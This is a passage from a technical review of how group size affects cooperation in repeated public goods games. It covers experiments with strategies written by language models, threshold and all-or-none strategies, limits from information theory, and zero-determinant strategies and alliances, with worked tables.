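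| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 | Collective users in groups of 4 | Collective users in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Welfare is the group's total earnings on a scale from the lowest possible total to the highest. In the public goods game it equals the proportion of possible contributions that players made, so players in the groups of 64 contributed almost nothing.

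In the collective risk game, everyone gets 2 if at least half the group pays 1. The total is lowest when the group falls one contributor short, because the contributions are wasted. If nobody paid, a group of 64 would score 24% and a group of four 14%. The large groups therefore did about as badly as if everyone had defected, and the difference in performance between group sizes is greater than it appears in the table.

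None of this is opponent shaping. A program responds to what its co-players did in earlier rounds, but it doesn't learn from experience and can't take account of how users will imitate each other after the game. A program that helps its co-players also raises the earnings of any defectors among them, which makes other users more likely to copy the defectors. The process is close to the one in Boyd and Richerson's model, except that strategies spread by imitation instead of reproduction, and language models wrote them.

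In the public goods game, the two columns differ in marginal return as well as group size. Willis and colleagues kept the multiplier at 2, so the marginal return was 0.5 in groups of four and about 0.03 in groups of 64. The experiment therefore fully includes the decline in each member's share that Olson described.

The shrinking share only slightly increases the disadvantage of players who contribute regardless of what others do. After getting back its own share, a contributor loses 0.5 a round in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. But users respond to earnings as a fraction of the possible range, which is wider in the larger group. On that scale, the disadvantage is 0.25 in the small group and 0.33 in the large one. A user that compares itself with a peer ahead by this much switches with a probability of 56% in the small group and 58% in the large one. Unconditional contributors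 are at a disadvantage at both sizes, so something else must have kept 40% of users collective in the groups of four.

Co-players' replies could plausibly explain the effect of group size. Suppose all of a player's co-players used proportional tit-for-tat. With an extra contribution in the first round, a player in a group of four would lose 0.5 and get back about 1.5 from the replies over the remaining 19 rounds. In a group of 64, the player would lose 0.97 and get back about 0.52. Twenty rounds are therefore enough for the replies to make up the loss in the small group but not in the large one. The programs don't all follow this rule, so the figures are only a rough indication of how strongly a fixed multiplier favours small groups.

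Willis and colleagues explain the small-group results differently. They think the collective attitude survives partly through group selection in both the public goods game and the shared resource game. A group of four sometimes consists entirely of collective users, and if such a group does very well, other users copy its members. When 40% of users are collective, a collective user's three co-players are all collective about 6% of the time. In a group of 64, this practically never happens.

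Their own check leaves it unclear how much of this depends on luck. They had written that playing only four games per generation preserves the differences in earnings that come from lucky groupings, and that more games would average these differences out. But when they raised the number from four to sixteen, welfare in the groups of four barely changed, at 63%, and the share of collective users stayed at 40%. This suggests that collective users earn enough to survive on average across all the groups they land in. The same kind of average gain sustains reciprocators in Boyd and Richerson's model.

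The strength of imitation had a larger effect. When users responded four times as strongly to differences in earnings, welfare in the public goods game was 49% in groups of four and 1% in groups of 64. When they responded a quarter as strongly, it was 71% and 19%. Small groups did far better in every version, but the percentages depend on how strongly users imitate each other, which nobody has measured for real users.

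Selfish programs written by GPT made up 65% of the population in groups of 64, compared with 9% in groups of four, and groups with a majority of such programs contribute almost nothing. The result for large groups therefore partly reflects one model's strategies.

The collective risk game provides better evidence that the shrinking share isn't the whole explanation. In that game, a player contributes 1 and receives 2 whatever the group's size, yet large groups still failed. A player's contribution is less likely to decide the outcome in a larger group. If everyone contributed half of the time, it would be decisive 38% of the time in a group of four and 10% in a group of 64. A larger group also needs many more players to contribute in the same round, and they have no way of agreeing on who will do it.

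Language models can also play the game directly, choosing a move each round. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Players could join a version in which they could pay to reward or punish individual members. The average contribution ranged from 5.4 out of 20 tokens with OpenAI's o1-mini to 18.7 with Meta's Llama 3.3. These models are now old, but they differed so much at a single group size that comparing a study of small groups of one model with a study of large groups of another would reveal little about the effect of size.

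### When players see only the group's total

Every program in the study by Willis and colleagues had to decide how to respond to a count without knowing whose actions had produced it. This is difficult even for players who share a goal. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) studied a game in which the players in a group try to make their numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, they learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much, but not what the others chose.

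Suppose five players learn that their total is 25 too low. If each adds 25, the next total is 100 too high, but if each adds 5, they hit the target. In a larger group, each player should correct a smaller share of the error and has to rely more on the others to correct the rest.

Maini and colleagues compared language models with human groups from a 2011 experiment, using the same group sizes, from 2 to 17. A game ended after 15 rounds if the group hadn't solved it. When players learned the size of the error, human groups of two or three needed 4.3 rounds on average, and groups of ten or more needed 11.1. DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers asked to reason before answering, averaged 5.4 rounds in the small groups and 12.9 in the large ones. Llama 3.3, which answered without reasoning, took 11.3 rounds in the small groups and never solved the game in the large ones.

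Human groups corrected about 77% of the error on average, while groups of language models corrected about 139%, so the models tended to overshoot. Some people, 4% of players in the smallest groups and 19% in the largest, kept the same number for a whole game and let the others adjust. This left fewer players reacting to the same signal, which in effect made the group smaller. No group of language models contained such a player.

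The evidence on large groups is thin, since it comes from one group of ten, one of sixteen and two of seventeen, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. The game is also not a social dilemma, because everyone wins or loses together. It is still useful here because it removes the conflict of interest and leaves the problem of responding to a total. Groups got worse at this as they grew, so when cooperation falls among learning agents, it has not necessarily become less rewarding.

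### Comparisons that are still missing

Each experiment in this section changes several things along with group size. In the public goods game of Willis and colleagues, a larger group has a lower marginal return, weaker replies and fewer groups made up of similar strategies. Raising the multiplier in proportion to group size would remove the first difference. With a multiplier of 32 in groups of 64, the marginal return would be 0.5, as in groups of four, and by the same calculation as before, an extra contribution in the first round would cost 0.5 and return about 8. If contributions still collapsed, a lower marginal return couldn't be the cause.

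Experiments on shaping need to separate the incentive to cooperate from the difficulty of learning about it. Souly and colleagues gave naive learners 100 rounds per update in every group, although a shaper's reply takes several times as long to detect among five players as among three. Longer episodes for the larger groups would show whether the shaper's replies had become too weak or only too hard to notice. It would also help to report how many co-players the shaper won over, alongside the rescaled total.

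Testing the effect of the reply itself would require changing the moves available to players. Hamburger proved that a linear public goods game has the same payoffs as a set of two-player games that everyone plays at once. Researchers could train learners of the same kind on both versions, with one move for everybody in the first and a separate move for each co-player in the second. The number of players and the payoffs for a single round would be identical, so a difference in cooperation would come from whether a player can direct its reply at one other player.

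## Threshold strategies: making a single action decisive, and what errors do to it

*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) begins with a passage from David Hume, in which two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each knows that the whole project will be abandoned if he fails to do his part. Hume thought a thousand people could never manage this, but a strict threshold puts each of them in the neighbours' position, because any one of them can end the project alone. This is why a hundred players with r at 1.5 needed to expect only three rounds together under the strictest threshold. That figure assumes nobody makes mistakes.

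### Putting all the influence in one place

Under the proportional rule, every extra contributor has the same small influence on a co-player, 1/(n − 1). Under a threshold strategy, an extra contributor switches the co-player from defecting to contributing if the count was exactly one short of the threshold, and otherwise has no effect. A player who picks a new threshold uniformly at random from 1 to n − 1 each round is playing proportional tit-for-tat.

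Suppose Ben requires at least a contributors among his n − 1 co-players, and Ann is one of them. Ann is pivotal for Ben if exactly a − 1 of the remaining n − 2 players contributed. If each of those contributes independently with probability p, the chance of this is:

(number of ways to choose a − 1 players from n − 2) × pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵃ

Suppose one player in a group of five contributes only if at least two of the other four did so in the previous round. The action of any one of those four is decisive when exactly one of the remaining three contributes. If each of the three contributes independently half the time, the chance of this is 3 × 1/8, or about 0.38.

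| Players | Threshold | Influence under the proportional rule | Chance of being pivotal if others contribute half the time | Chance of being pivotal if others contribute a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 21 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.08 | about 1 in 25 billion |

When the threshold is near the usual number of contributors, Ann's influence falls roughly as 1/√n instead of 1/n. In the group of 101, she has eight times the influence she would have under the proportional rule. If the others contribute only a fifth of the time, she has practically none. Lowering the threshold to 20 would restore her chance of being pivotal to about 0.10, so her influence depends on how far the threshold is from the number of people who usually contribute.

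Ann's influence on the group as a whole can even grow with group size. If all her co-players use the threshold in the table and each contributes half the time, one contribution from her brings about 1.5 extra contributions in the next round in a group of five, 3.5 in a group of 21 and 8 in a group of 101. Under the proportional rule, it brings one extra contribution at every group size. But if r stays at 1.5, eight extra contributions in a group of 101 add only 0.12 to Ann's payoff, while her own contribution lowers it by 0.985.

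### The most influence that any rule can give

No rule can give every player more influence than a threshold rule can. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (2000) showed this in *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*. They considered N players who each send a signal and a rule that turns the signals into a collective outcome. A player's influence is how much its action can change the probability of that outcome. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky proved that influence is greatest when the players' signals all have the same distribution and a simple majority decides. Majority rule is a threshold rule with the threshold in the middle.

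They also found a limit on how many players can have more than a given amount of influence, and this limit doesn't depend on N. If every signal is a fair coin flip, for example, majority rule gives each player an influence of at least 0.1 in groups of up to 63. In a larger group, a rule can still give 63 players that much influence, but the rest must have less.

The proof requires the players' signals to be independent. Becker's *On the Number of alpha-Pivotal Players* derives a somewhat weaker limit that needs only pairwise independence, meaning that one player's signal carries no information about any other player's. Some independence is essential. Suppose players fail to contribute only when a storm stops all of them at once, which happens 5% of the time. In the other 95% of rounds, a player under the strictest threshold is pivotal, however large the group.

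Observing each person's actions doesn't necessarily restore individual influence either. *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) analyses games between one large player and many small ones, such as a government and its citizens, in which each small player's actions are observed separately but with noise. If the number of actions available to the large player stays limited as the number of small players grows, the equilibria approach those of a game with infinitely many small players, in which no single small player matters. For example, a government that can only raise or lower one tax must respond to everyone in the same way, even if it has a record of each citizen's actions. The result wouldn't apply to a government that could fine people separately, because its possible actions would multiply with the number of citizens.

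### One mistake, or one free rider

Sugaya and Wolitzky illustrate the effect of mistakes with an N-player prisoner's dilemma in which everyone learns after each round only whether all players cooperated. Without mistakes, each player's choice determines what everyone learns when the rest cooperate, and cooperation requires the same patience for every N. If each player instead sometimes independently does the opposite of what it intended, somebody in a large group nearly always defects by accident, so an additional defection rarely changes what the players learn.

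A more lenient threshold avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose 21 players all intend to contribute, but each accidentally fails to in 5% of rounds. They all stop contributing for good if more than a certain number fail in the same round.

| Failures tolerated | Rounds until accidents end cooperation, on average | Chance that one player's action is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 36% |
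| 1 | 3.5 | 38% |
| 2 | 12 | 19% |
| 3 | 53 | 6% |
| 4 | 309 | 1.3% |

A group that tolerates four failures can expect to cooperate for hundreds of rounds, but a player who withholds on purpose will almost always go unpunished. If the group tolerates none, withholding is decisive in more than a third of rounds, but so little future cooperation is expected that the player loses hardly anything by ending it.

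To see which thresholds can deter a selfish player, compare what it saves by withholding, 1 − r/n, with what it risks. The risk is the chance of being decisive multiplied by the value of continued cooperation, which starts a round later:

δ × (chance of being decisive) × (value of continued cooperation) ≥ 1 − r/n

When r is 1.5, a threshold that tolerates no failures or one failure can't satisfy this condition, however patient the players are. A threshold that tolerates two or three failures can satisfy it if players expect at least 87 rounds together, and one that tolerates four requires about 280.

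The table below repeats this calculation for other group sizes, using for each the number of tolerated failures that requires the fewest rounds when r is 1.5. The figures follow from the game's definitions and aren't published results.

| Players | Failures tolerated | Rounds needed if r stays at 1.5 | Rounds needed if r/n stays at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 13 | 1.1 |
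| 21 | 3 | 87 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 7 | 1,600 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 14 | 141,000 | 13 |

Under the proportional rule, a group of 100 with r = 1.5 needed nearly 200 rounds. When accidents affect 5% of actions, a threshold that looked far better than the proportional rule becomes useless in large groups unless the marginal return stays high.

### When everyone shares the penalty

Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that the rapid growth in the third column isn't peculiar to this example. If the players' future payoffs move together along a line, as they do when everyone suffers the same penalty, an equilibrium can support cooperation only if the players' patience, measured as the expected number of rounds, grows exponentially with the size of the group. This is true however accurately the players observe each other, and even if they remember the whole history of play.

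The theorem has two main assumptions: each player's action includes independent noise that doesn't shrink below a fixed level as the group grows, and the range of payoffs in a single round stays within a fixed limit. The linear public goods game meets the second condition if r is fixed, but not if the marginal return is fixed, because each player's payoff from full cooperation then grows with the group. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the last column of the table.

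Under the same two assumptions, Sugaya and Wolitzky also derived a limit that applies to every equilibrium, including those in which players reply to individuals. It depends on the channel capacity C, a measure from information theory of how much the players' observations can reveal about what everyone did. The average amount that a player could gain in one round by changing its action is at most:

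√(δ/(1 − δ) × C/N) × (range of payoffs) × (a factor that depends on the noise)

In the public goods game, every intended contribution means passing up a gain, so if this limit is close to zero, almost no one can be contributing. To keep the limit from shrinking as N grows, either C or the expected number of rounds has to grow too. A signal that reports only whether the group met a threshold has at most two values, so C is bounded and the number of rounds has to grow in proportion to N. If players see the exact number of contributors, C can grow only as the logarithm of N, which helps very little. If they get a separate report on each player, C can grow in proportion to N, and the limit doesn't get stricter in larger groups.

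An average can hide exceptions, as in Sugaya and Wolitzky's example of a seller who chooses high or low quality and many buyers who want to buy only if the quality is high. Only the seller is tempted to cheat, so watching the seller is enough to sustain good behaviour with any number of buyers.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also showed that separate reports don't have to be complete. If an audit reveals each player's action with some fixed probability in every round, a large group can cooperate as long as the expected number of rounds grows faster than the logarithm of N. The audits work because the group can penalise the person it caught. They cite the federation of Quebec maple syrup producers, which has more than 7,000 members and produces over 90% of Canada's syrup. The federation monitors each member's sales and can fine members, impound their syrup or seize their farms, rather than relying on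 the threat of a price war that would hurt every member.

Sugaya and Wolitzky show that players in a public goods game can create unequal payoffs by contributing at different rates, which makes this kind of penalty possible even though a player who withholds does so from everybody. In the group of five with r = 2, suppose the player who was caught has to contribute every round for a while, and the other four contribute only half the time. That player earns 0.2 a round and the others earn 0.7, compared with 1 each under full cooperation. The penalty works only if the group knows who the offender was and the offender prefers serving it to facing a longer one.

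A strict threshold fails in a large group if a few members always defect, even if nobody makes mistakes. In work on repeated games with "bad apples", Sugaya and Wolitzky argue that a large society is very likely to contain such people. If each person has a 1% chance of being one, a group of a hundred has a 63% chance of including at least one. Cooperation among the others then survives only if they can hold the defectors to less than the average payoff. Nobody can do that by withholding from a common pool, because in every round a defector earns exactly one contribution more than each contributor.

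### Stopping for one round

Under the strategies described so far, a group that misses its threshold stops contributing forever. A group could instead stop briefly and try again. Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014) found in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* that evolution favours a strategy of this kind, which they call all-or-none. A player using it contributes after a round in which everyone contributed or everyone withheld, and withholds after any other round.

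If one player withholds by accident, everyone using the strategy withholds in the next round. That round is unanimous, so they all contribute in the following one. The group therefore loses one round of cooperation after a mistake. A player who deliberately withholds in every round gets the others' contributions every second round. In the group of five with r = 2, this player alternates between earning 1.6 and 0, an average of 0.8, compared with 1 from cooperating.

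Pinheiro and colleagues tested all-or-none by simulating evolution among all strategies that respond to the number of contributors in the previous round. There are 128 such strategies for groups of five and 4,096 for groups of ten. In a population of 100, players met in random groups and copied those who earned more. The game lasted 25 rounds on average, and each player did the opposite of what it intended 5% of the time. For every group size from two to ten, the population spent at least three quarters of the time with strategies that contributed after a unanimous round. In larger groups, evolution selected less clearly for withholding after a mixed round.

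In groups of five, contributing after a unanimous round remained dominant up to an error rate of 20%. At error rates between about 1% and 10%, evolution also clearly favoured withholding after mixed rounds, especially those with one contributor or one defector. At higher error rates, the successful strategies became more tolerant and treated nearly unanimous rounds as unanimous.

When players make mistakes, all-or-none has an advantage over the older threshold versions of tit-for-tat. Unconditional contributors can spread by chance among players who use those older rules, and defectors can then exploit the contributors. All-or-none players exploit unconditional contributors themselves. After a mistake, they withhold while the unconditional contributors keep giving, and they go on withholding because the round was mixed. But like other reciprocal strategies, all-or-none does better than defection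 only once enough of the population uses it. The share required is smaller when r is larger.

Pinheiro and colleagues conclude that all-or-none dominates independently of group size, but their payoffs make that result much easier to obtain. They held the marginal return at 0.85, so r rose from 1.7 in pairs to 8.5 in groups of ten. In a group of ten, a player who withheld saved 0.15 but then lost 7.5 because the group did not cooperate in the next round. More generally, stopping cooperation for one round deters withholding only if δ(r − 1) is at least 1 − r/n. When r is 1.5, groups of more than three cannot meet this condition.

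The strategy would also work poorly in groups much larger than ten, because unanimity becomes rare. If everyone uses all-or-none and 5% of actions go wrong, players contribute 86% of the time in pairs, 75% in groups of five and 59% in groups of ten. In groups of fifty the figure would be 12%, since only 8% of rounds would be unanimous. The tolerance that evolved at high error rates would help, but it would also let somebody withhold unnoticed.

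A strategy can also combine a threshold with a graded reply. Zhang and Perc (2016), in *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, simulated 400 players in groups of 20 who competed within their groups and whose groups sometimes fought each other. Players could give any amount and chose from 27 ways of responding to the group's average contribution. The strategy that took over about 90% of the population gives nothing when the average is low and everything when everyone else does. Contributions settled at around 80% of the maximum, though larger groups still cooperated less. Players who matched the average did much worse, because a few mutants who gave when others didn't could draw them into contributing, which benefited free riders.

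### Longer memories

A player who looks back over several rounds can tolerate an isolated failure and still respond to a persistent one. Stewart and Plotkin (2016) asked in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* whether such memory makes cooperation more likely to evolve. In their model, players remember how often they and their co-players contributed over the last m rounds of an endless public goods game.

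They measured the prospects for cooperation by picking strategies at random. Among those that sustain full cooperation when everyone uses them, they calculated the proportion that no other kind of strategy can invade. They did the same for strategies that sustain full defection, and checked the results by testing a million random strategies of each type against 100,000 mutants. Resistant cooperative strategies became rarer relative to resistant defecting ones as groups grew with memory fixed at one round, and more common as memory grew with players meeting in pairs. A longer memory made a randomly chosen cooperative strategy more likely to punish rare defection effectively.

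Stewart and Plotkin then let memory length evolve in a population of ten players. When they played in pairs, they evolved longer memories, cooperators replaced defectors, and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. When all ten played in one group, memory had reached only two rounds after 50,000 generations, and defection remained more common. Longer memories gave no advantage against a resistant strategy, but they spread in pairs because their users were better at invading strategies that weren't resistant.

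Going from two to ten players changes more than the number of replies a player has to consider. The total benefit from a contribution stayed at 1.2, so the contributor's marginal return fell from 0.6 to 0.12. Stewart and Plotkin give the growing incentive to defect as the intuitive reason for their result. The group of ten was also the entire population, so any penalty on a defector fell equally on everyone it competed against and couldn't reduce its payoff relative to theirs. When the population is much larger than the group, members of other groups keep cooperating and overtake the defector. In that case, Stewart and Plotkin found that some resistant cooperative strategies exist for groups of any size.

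Larger groups also need a longer memory to recognise a persistent free rider. Suppose players see only the total contribution, and each accidentally fails to contribute 5% of the time. Over m rounds in a group of n players, a free rider lowers the total by about 0.95m, while accidents make it vary by about 0.22√(nm) in either direction. Players have to look back about two rounds in a group of ten, and 21 in a group of a hundred, for the free rider's effect to be twice as large as this variation. With a long memory, players can thus tell that somebody is free-riding but not who, and Sugaya and Wolitzky's result on shared penalties still applies.

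### What a learner can pick up from a threshold

A threshold can make a reply much easier for a learner to notice. By the earlier estimate, a learner in a group of fifty needs about 470,000 rounds to detect one co-player's proportional reply if the others contribute at random half the time. If the co-player uses a threshold of 25 instead, about 15,000 rounds are enough. But if the others contribute only a tenth of the time, the learner's action is decisive less than once in 100 billion rounds, so the learner has practically no chance of noticing the reply.

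The same contrast determines what learners do in small groups. Suppose one conditional player is in a group of five with four naive learners, and the marginal return is 0.75. Each learner slowly adjusts its probability of contributing to raise its average payoff. Contributing lowers its payoff by 0.25, and an extra contribution from the conditional player raises it by 0.75, so a learner contributes more if its action is decisive more than a third of the time. Under the proportional rule, its influence is always a quarter, so all four learn to withhold. Under a threshold, the outcome depends on their initial probability of contributing, which the table assumes is the same for all four.

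| Threshold | Learners stop contributing if they start below | Otherwise they settle at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no such level | 31% |
| 2 | 16% | 55% |
| 3 | 45% | 84% |
| 4 | 69% | 100% |

With a threshold of one, even learners that almost never contribute get a strong signal, because when one does contribute, it is usually the only contributor and therefore decisive. The signal weakens as the others begin to contribute. With a threshold of four, learners can reach full cooperation only if they already contribute most of the time.

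A conditional player can get the benefits of both by changing its threshold. It starts with a threshold of one and waits until contributions reach about 31%, which is enough for a threshold of two to raise them to 55%. A threshold of three then raises them to 84%, and a threshold of four to 100%. This would be opponent shaping in the full sense, but the result is calculated from the payoffs, and none of the experiments described above tested it.

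The method stops working in slightly larger groups, even with the marginal return still at 0.75. It works in a group of six, but in a group of seven, contributions settle at 33% under a threshold of two, and a threshold of three works only if they start at 34% or more. Chance variation might close that gap. In a group of ten, contributions stall at 20%. No threshold from three to seven makes a learner decisive often enough there, and a threshold of eight works only if learners already contribute about 80% of the time.

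## Alliances: how much one player can enforce, and how many it takes to enforce more

One conditional player could lead four or five naive learners to full cooperation by raising its threshold step by step, but it could not lead nine. Zero-determinant strategies seemed to give a single player much more control. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can use them to force the two players' payoffs into a fixed linear relation, whatever the other player does. *Cooperation and control in multiplayer social dilemmas* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2014) extended the idea to groups and to alliances within them.

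### A relation that nobody else can change

A player using a zero-determinant strategy in a group enforces this relation:

mean payoff of the others = s × own payoff + (1 − s) × l

The player chooses the slope s, which determines how closely the others' mean payoff follows its own, and the baseline l, which everyone earns if they all use the strategy. Hilbe and colleagues distinguish four kinds of strategy, given here for the linear public goods game with contributions of 1.

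| Kind | Slope and baseline | What the player enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | s = 1 | The others earn the same as the player, on average |
| Extortionate | s between 0 and 1, l = 0 | The others earn only a fraction s of what the player earns |
| Generous | s between 0 and 1, l = r − 1 | The others fall short of the full-cooperation payoff by only a fraction s of the player's own shortfall |
| Equalizer | s = 0 | The others earn l on average |

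Under this strategy, the player subtracts the others' mean payoff from the right-hand side of the relation after each round. Its next probability of contributing is its last action (1 for contributing, 0 for withholding) shifted by an amount proportional to that difference. A probability can't keep rising or falling, so in an endless game these shifts average out to zero. The differences must then average out to zero too, which gives the relation the player wanted, whatever the others do.

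Proportional tit-for-tat is the fair strategy. In the long run, a player using it contributes as often as its co-players do on average, and everyone gets the same amount from the pool, so the player's payoff equals its co-players' average. Fair strategies exist in every social dilemma and at every group size. They also come close to fairness quickly, since over 20 rounds the expected payoffs per round can differ by at most 0.05.

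### What one player can enforce as the group grows

The other three kinds become more limited in larger groups. A lone player can fix the others' mean payoff in the linear game only if n ≤ 2r/(r − 1), which allows up to four players when r is 2.

This is because the others can also benefit each other. In a group of five with r = 2, four co-players who all contribute earn 0.6 each even if the fifth player gives nothing. If none of them contributes, the fifth player can give each of them at most 0.4. The fifth player therefore cannot hold them to the same payoff in both cases. In a group of four, both figures are 0.5, so a lone player can fix the co-players' payoff only at that level.

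A lone extortioner's power also has a limit. The extortion factor, 1/s, is the ratio of the player's payoff to the others' mean payoff, and it can be at most (n − 1)r/((n − 1)r − n). The table gives both limits for r = 2.

| Players | Levels at which a lone player can fix the others' mean payoff | Greatest extortion factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 only | 3 |
| 5 | none | 2.67 |
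| 10 | none | 2.25 |
| 50 | none | 2.04 |

The greatest extortion factor keeps falling towards 2, or r/(r − 1) in general, as the group grows. One player in fifty can guarantee itself twice what the others earn, but a player who never contributes gets exactly the same ratio. In the group of three, a free rider with two steady contributors earns 1.33 while they earn 0.33 each, a factor of 4. At this greatest factor, a player using the extortion strategy never contributes again after withholding once. The factor therefore measures how much more a free rider earns than the contributors, and is a poor measure of influence.

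A higher marginal return, which made reciprocity workable in large groups, doesn't help an equalizer. With the marginal return held at 0.75, a lone player can fix the others' mean payoff only in groups of up to three, because in larger groups the co-players profit too much from each other's contributions. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, which derives the strategies independently, also concludes that adding participants or raising the multiplier weakens the player's control.

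### Why control of the mean leaves the dilemma in place

When one player uses an extortionate strategy, the co-players' mean payoff rises and falls with the extortioner's. Hilbe and colleagues point out that the co-players therefore do best collectively by contributing in every round. In a two-player game, this gives the only co-player a reason to cooperate if it seeks a higher payoff, but in a larger group each co-player compares its own cost with its own gain.

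Suppose an extortioner in the group of five enforces a factor of 2. If the other four always contribute, it contributes in two rounds out of seven and earns 1.43 per round, while they earn 0.71 each. If none of the four contributed, they would earn nothing. But when one co-player switches from never contributing to always contributing, the extortioner contributes in only one more round out of 14. This extra contribution earns the co-player 0.03 per round, while the co-player loses 0.6 per round on its own contributions.

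Proportional tit-for-tat does better, returning a quarter of a contribution, which is worth 0.1. By the same calculation, no other zero-determinant strategy in the linear game gives a co-player a stronger incentive. The earlier limit for a lone player using the proportional rule, r ≥ n − 1, therefore applies to a lone player using any of these strategies.

An equalizer can make contributing less attractive. In a group of three with r = 2, suppose one player fixes the mean payoff of the other two at 0.5. If neither contributes, each gets 0.5. If one always contributes and the other never does, the contributor gets 0 and the other gets 1. Contributing therefore lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 a round, compared with 0.33 in a single round without the equalizer. The loss is larger because the equalizer contributes less when the others contribute more.

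Ueda (2026) observes in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* that these strategies produce mutual cooperation through the opponent's learning, not through rationality, which makes the problem one of controlling other agents. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) leaves open how much control a player has over an opponent that adapts.

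The evidence from people comes from two-player games. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, participants played against computers. When the game was long enough and participants knew they faced a computer, more than half of the extortionate strategies ended up earning more than they would have from mutual cooperation. In an earlier experiment cited by Hilbe and colleagues, people cooperated twice as often with generous strategies as with extortionate ones. Neither experiment tested whether a strategy could deter a third player from free riding.

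### How large an alliance has to be

Players can extend their control by using the same strategy. Suppose five players in a group of ten each enforce an extortion factor of 2 with r = 2. Each ally's co-players include the other four allies, who also earn well, so the outsiders must earn much less than the co-players' average. On average, the allies earn ten times as much as the outsiders. In general, k allies who each enforce a slope of s together enforce a slope of (s(n − 1) − (k − 1))/(n − k) between their mean payoff and that of the outsiders.

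An alliance can extort outsiders without limit once its share of the group reaches (r − 1)/r, which is half when r is 2. At that size it can also set the outsiders' mean payoff to any value from 0 to r − 1. There are then at most n/r outsiders, too few to profit from one another's contributions, so they depend on the allies for any gain. If the extortion factor is infinite, the outsiders earn nothing on average whatever they do, so they have no reason to contribute, even as a group.

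Giving each outsider an individual reason to contribute takes a far larger alliance. If k players use proportional tit-for-tat, each additional contribution by an outsider eventually leads to k/(n − k) contributions from the alliance. This covers the outsider's net cost only if k ≥ n − r, and no other zero-determinant alliance can do this with fewer members. This condition follows from the enforced relations and the payoffs, and isn't a published result. The table compares the number of allies needed for each purpose when r is 2.

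| Players | To fix the outsiders' mean payoff at some level | To fix it at any level from 0 to 1 | To make contributing pay for each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 50 | 17 | 25 | 48 |
| 100 | 34 | 50 | 98 |

With r fixed at 2, a fair alliance can therefore win over at most two outsiders, however large the group. If the marginal return is instead fixed at 0.75, an alliance of a quarter of the group is enough to win over the rest.

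Hilbe and colleagues also simulated alliances of different sizes in groups of seven with r = 3. Extortionate alliances gained the largest advantage over outsiders, fair ones reduced inequality the most, and generous ones earned the most in absolute terms once they were large enough. Fair and extortionate allies withhold contributions when an outsider exploits them, which also hurts the other allies. But the outsiders followed randomly chosen fixed strategies, so the simulation doesn't show how they would respond if they could change their behaviour.

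Alliances don't gain this power in every game. In the volunteer's dilemma described earlier, an outsider can always secure a payoff of 0.75 by volunteering, so even an alliance of all the other players has an extortion factor of at most 1.33.

### Counting the conditional cooperators

Proportional replies are weak because they spread the allies' response over all the outsiders. Suppose instead that k players will contribute in the next round only if one particular newcomer contributes now. The newcomer pays a net cost of 1 − r/n and gets r/n from each of the k contributions that follow. Contributing pays if kr/n is at least 1 − r/n, which rearranges to:

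k + 1 ≥ n/r

There must therefore be at least n/r conditional cooperators, including the newcomer. With one conditional player and one newcomer, this gives the earlier limit of n ≤ 2r. In a group of fifty with r = 2, twenty-five players would just break even, but because the reply comes a round later, a patience of 0.9 raises the number needed to twenty-eight.

Without the delay, the count is the size of the smallest subgroup that can gain by contributing while everyone else rides free. The economist Thomas Schelling made this minimum coalition central to his 1973 analysis of such dilemmas.

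The same number determines when players gain by defecting together. In *Cooperation Enforcement and Collusion Resistance in Repeated Public Goods Games*, Li and Hao (2018) show that players who stop contributing together while the rest continue are better off only if there are fewer than n/r of them. In the group of five, two players who stop each save 1 and lose 0.8. Three who stop each save 1 but lose 1.2, so a bloc of three has a reason to contribute even if nobody else would react to its defection.

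In Li and Hao's experiment with learners, three players had r = 2. One player followed a fixed strategy, announced in advance, of contributing until anyone withheld. When the other two learned independently, cooperation collapsed, but when they learned as an alliance, all three cooperated. Li and Hao attribute the success to the fixed player's strategy. But two players exceed the minimum coalition size of 1.5. Each contribution costs the pair 1 and returns 1.33 to it, so a pair that decides jointly should contribute whatever the third player does. The comparison shows how much joint decisions help, but it doesn't establish that the third player's threat was necessary.

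### Games that end and benefits with a threshold

The results so far assume that the zero-determinant player is in an endless game. Govaert and Cao (2019), in *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs*, work out which relations a player can still enforce when future rounds count for less. The less those rounds count, the narrower the range of enforceable relations. An extortionate player has to begin by withholding its contribution, and a generous player has to begin by contributing.

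At any patience below 1, strategies can no longer be exactly fair, because the opening move always retains some weight. But under proportional tit-for-tat, the gap between the player's payoff and the others' mean is at most 1 − δ per round, or 0.1 at a patience of 0.9. In a group of four with r = 2, the only level a lone equalizer could fix was 0.5. Govaert and Cao's conditions rule this case out, leaving only the group of three.

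Extortion requires less patience. In the group of five, a factor of 2 requires a patience of only 0.29. The greatest factor, 2.67, requires none, as expected, since the strategy then amounts to defecting.

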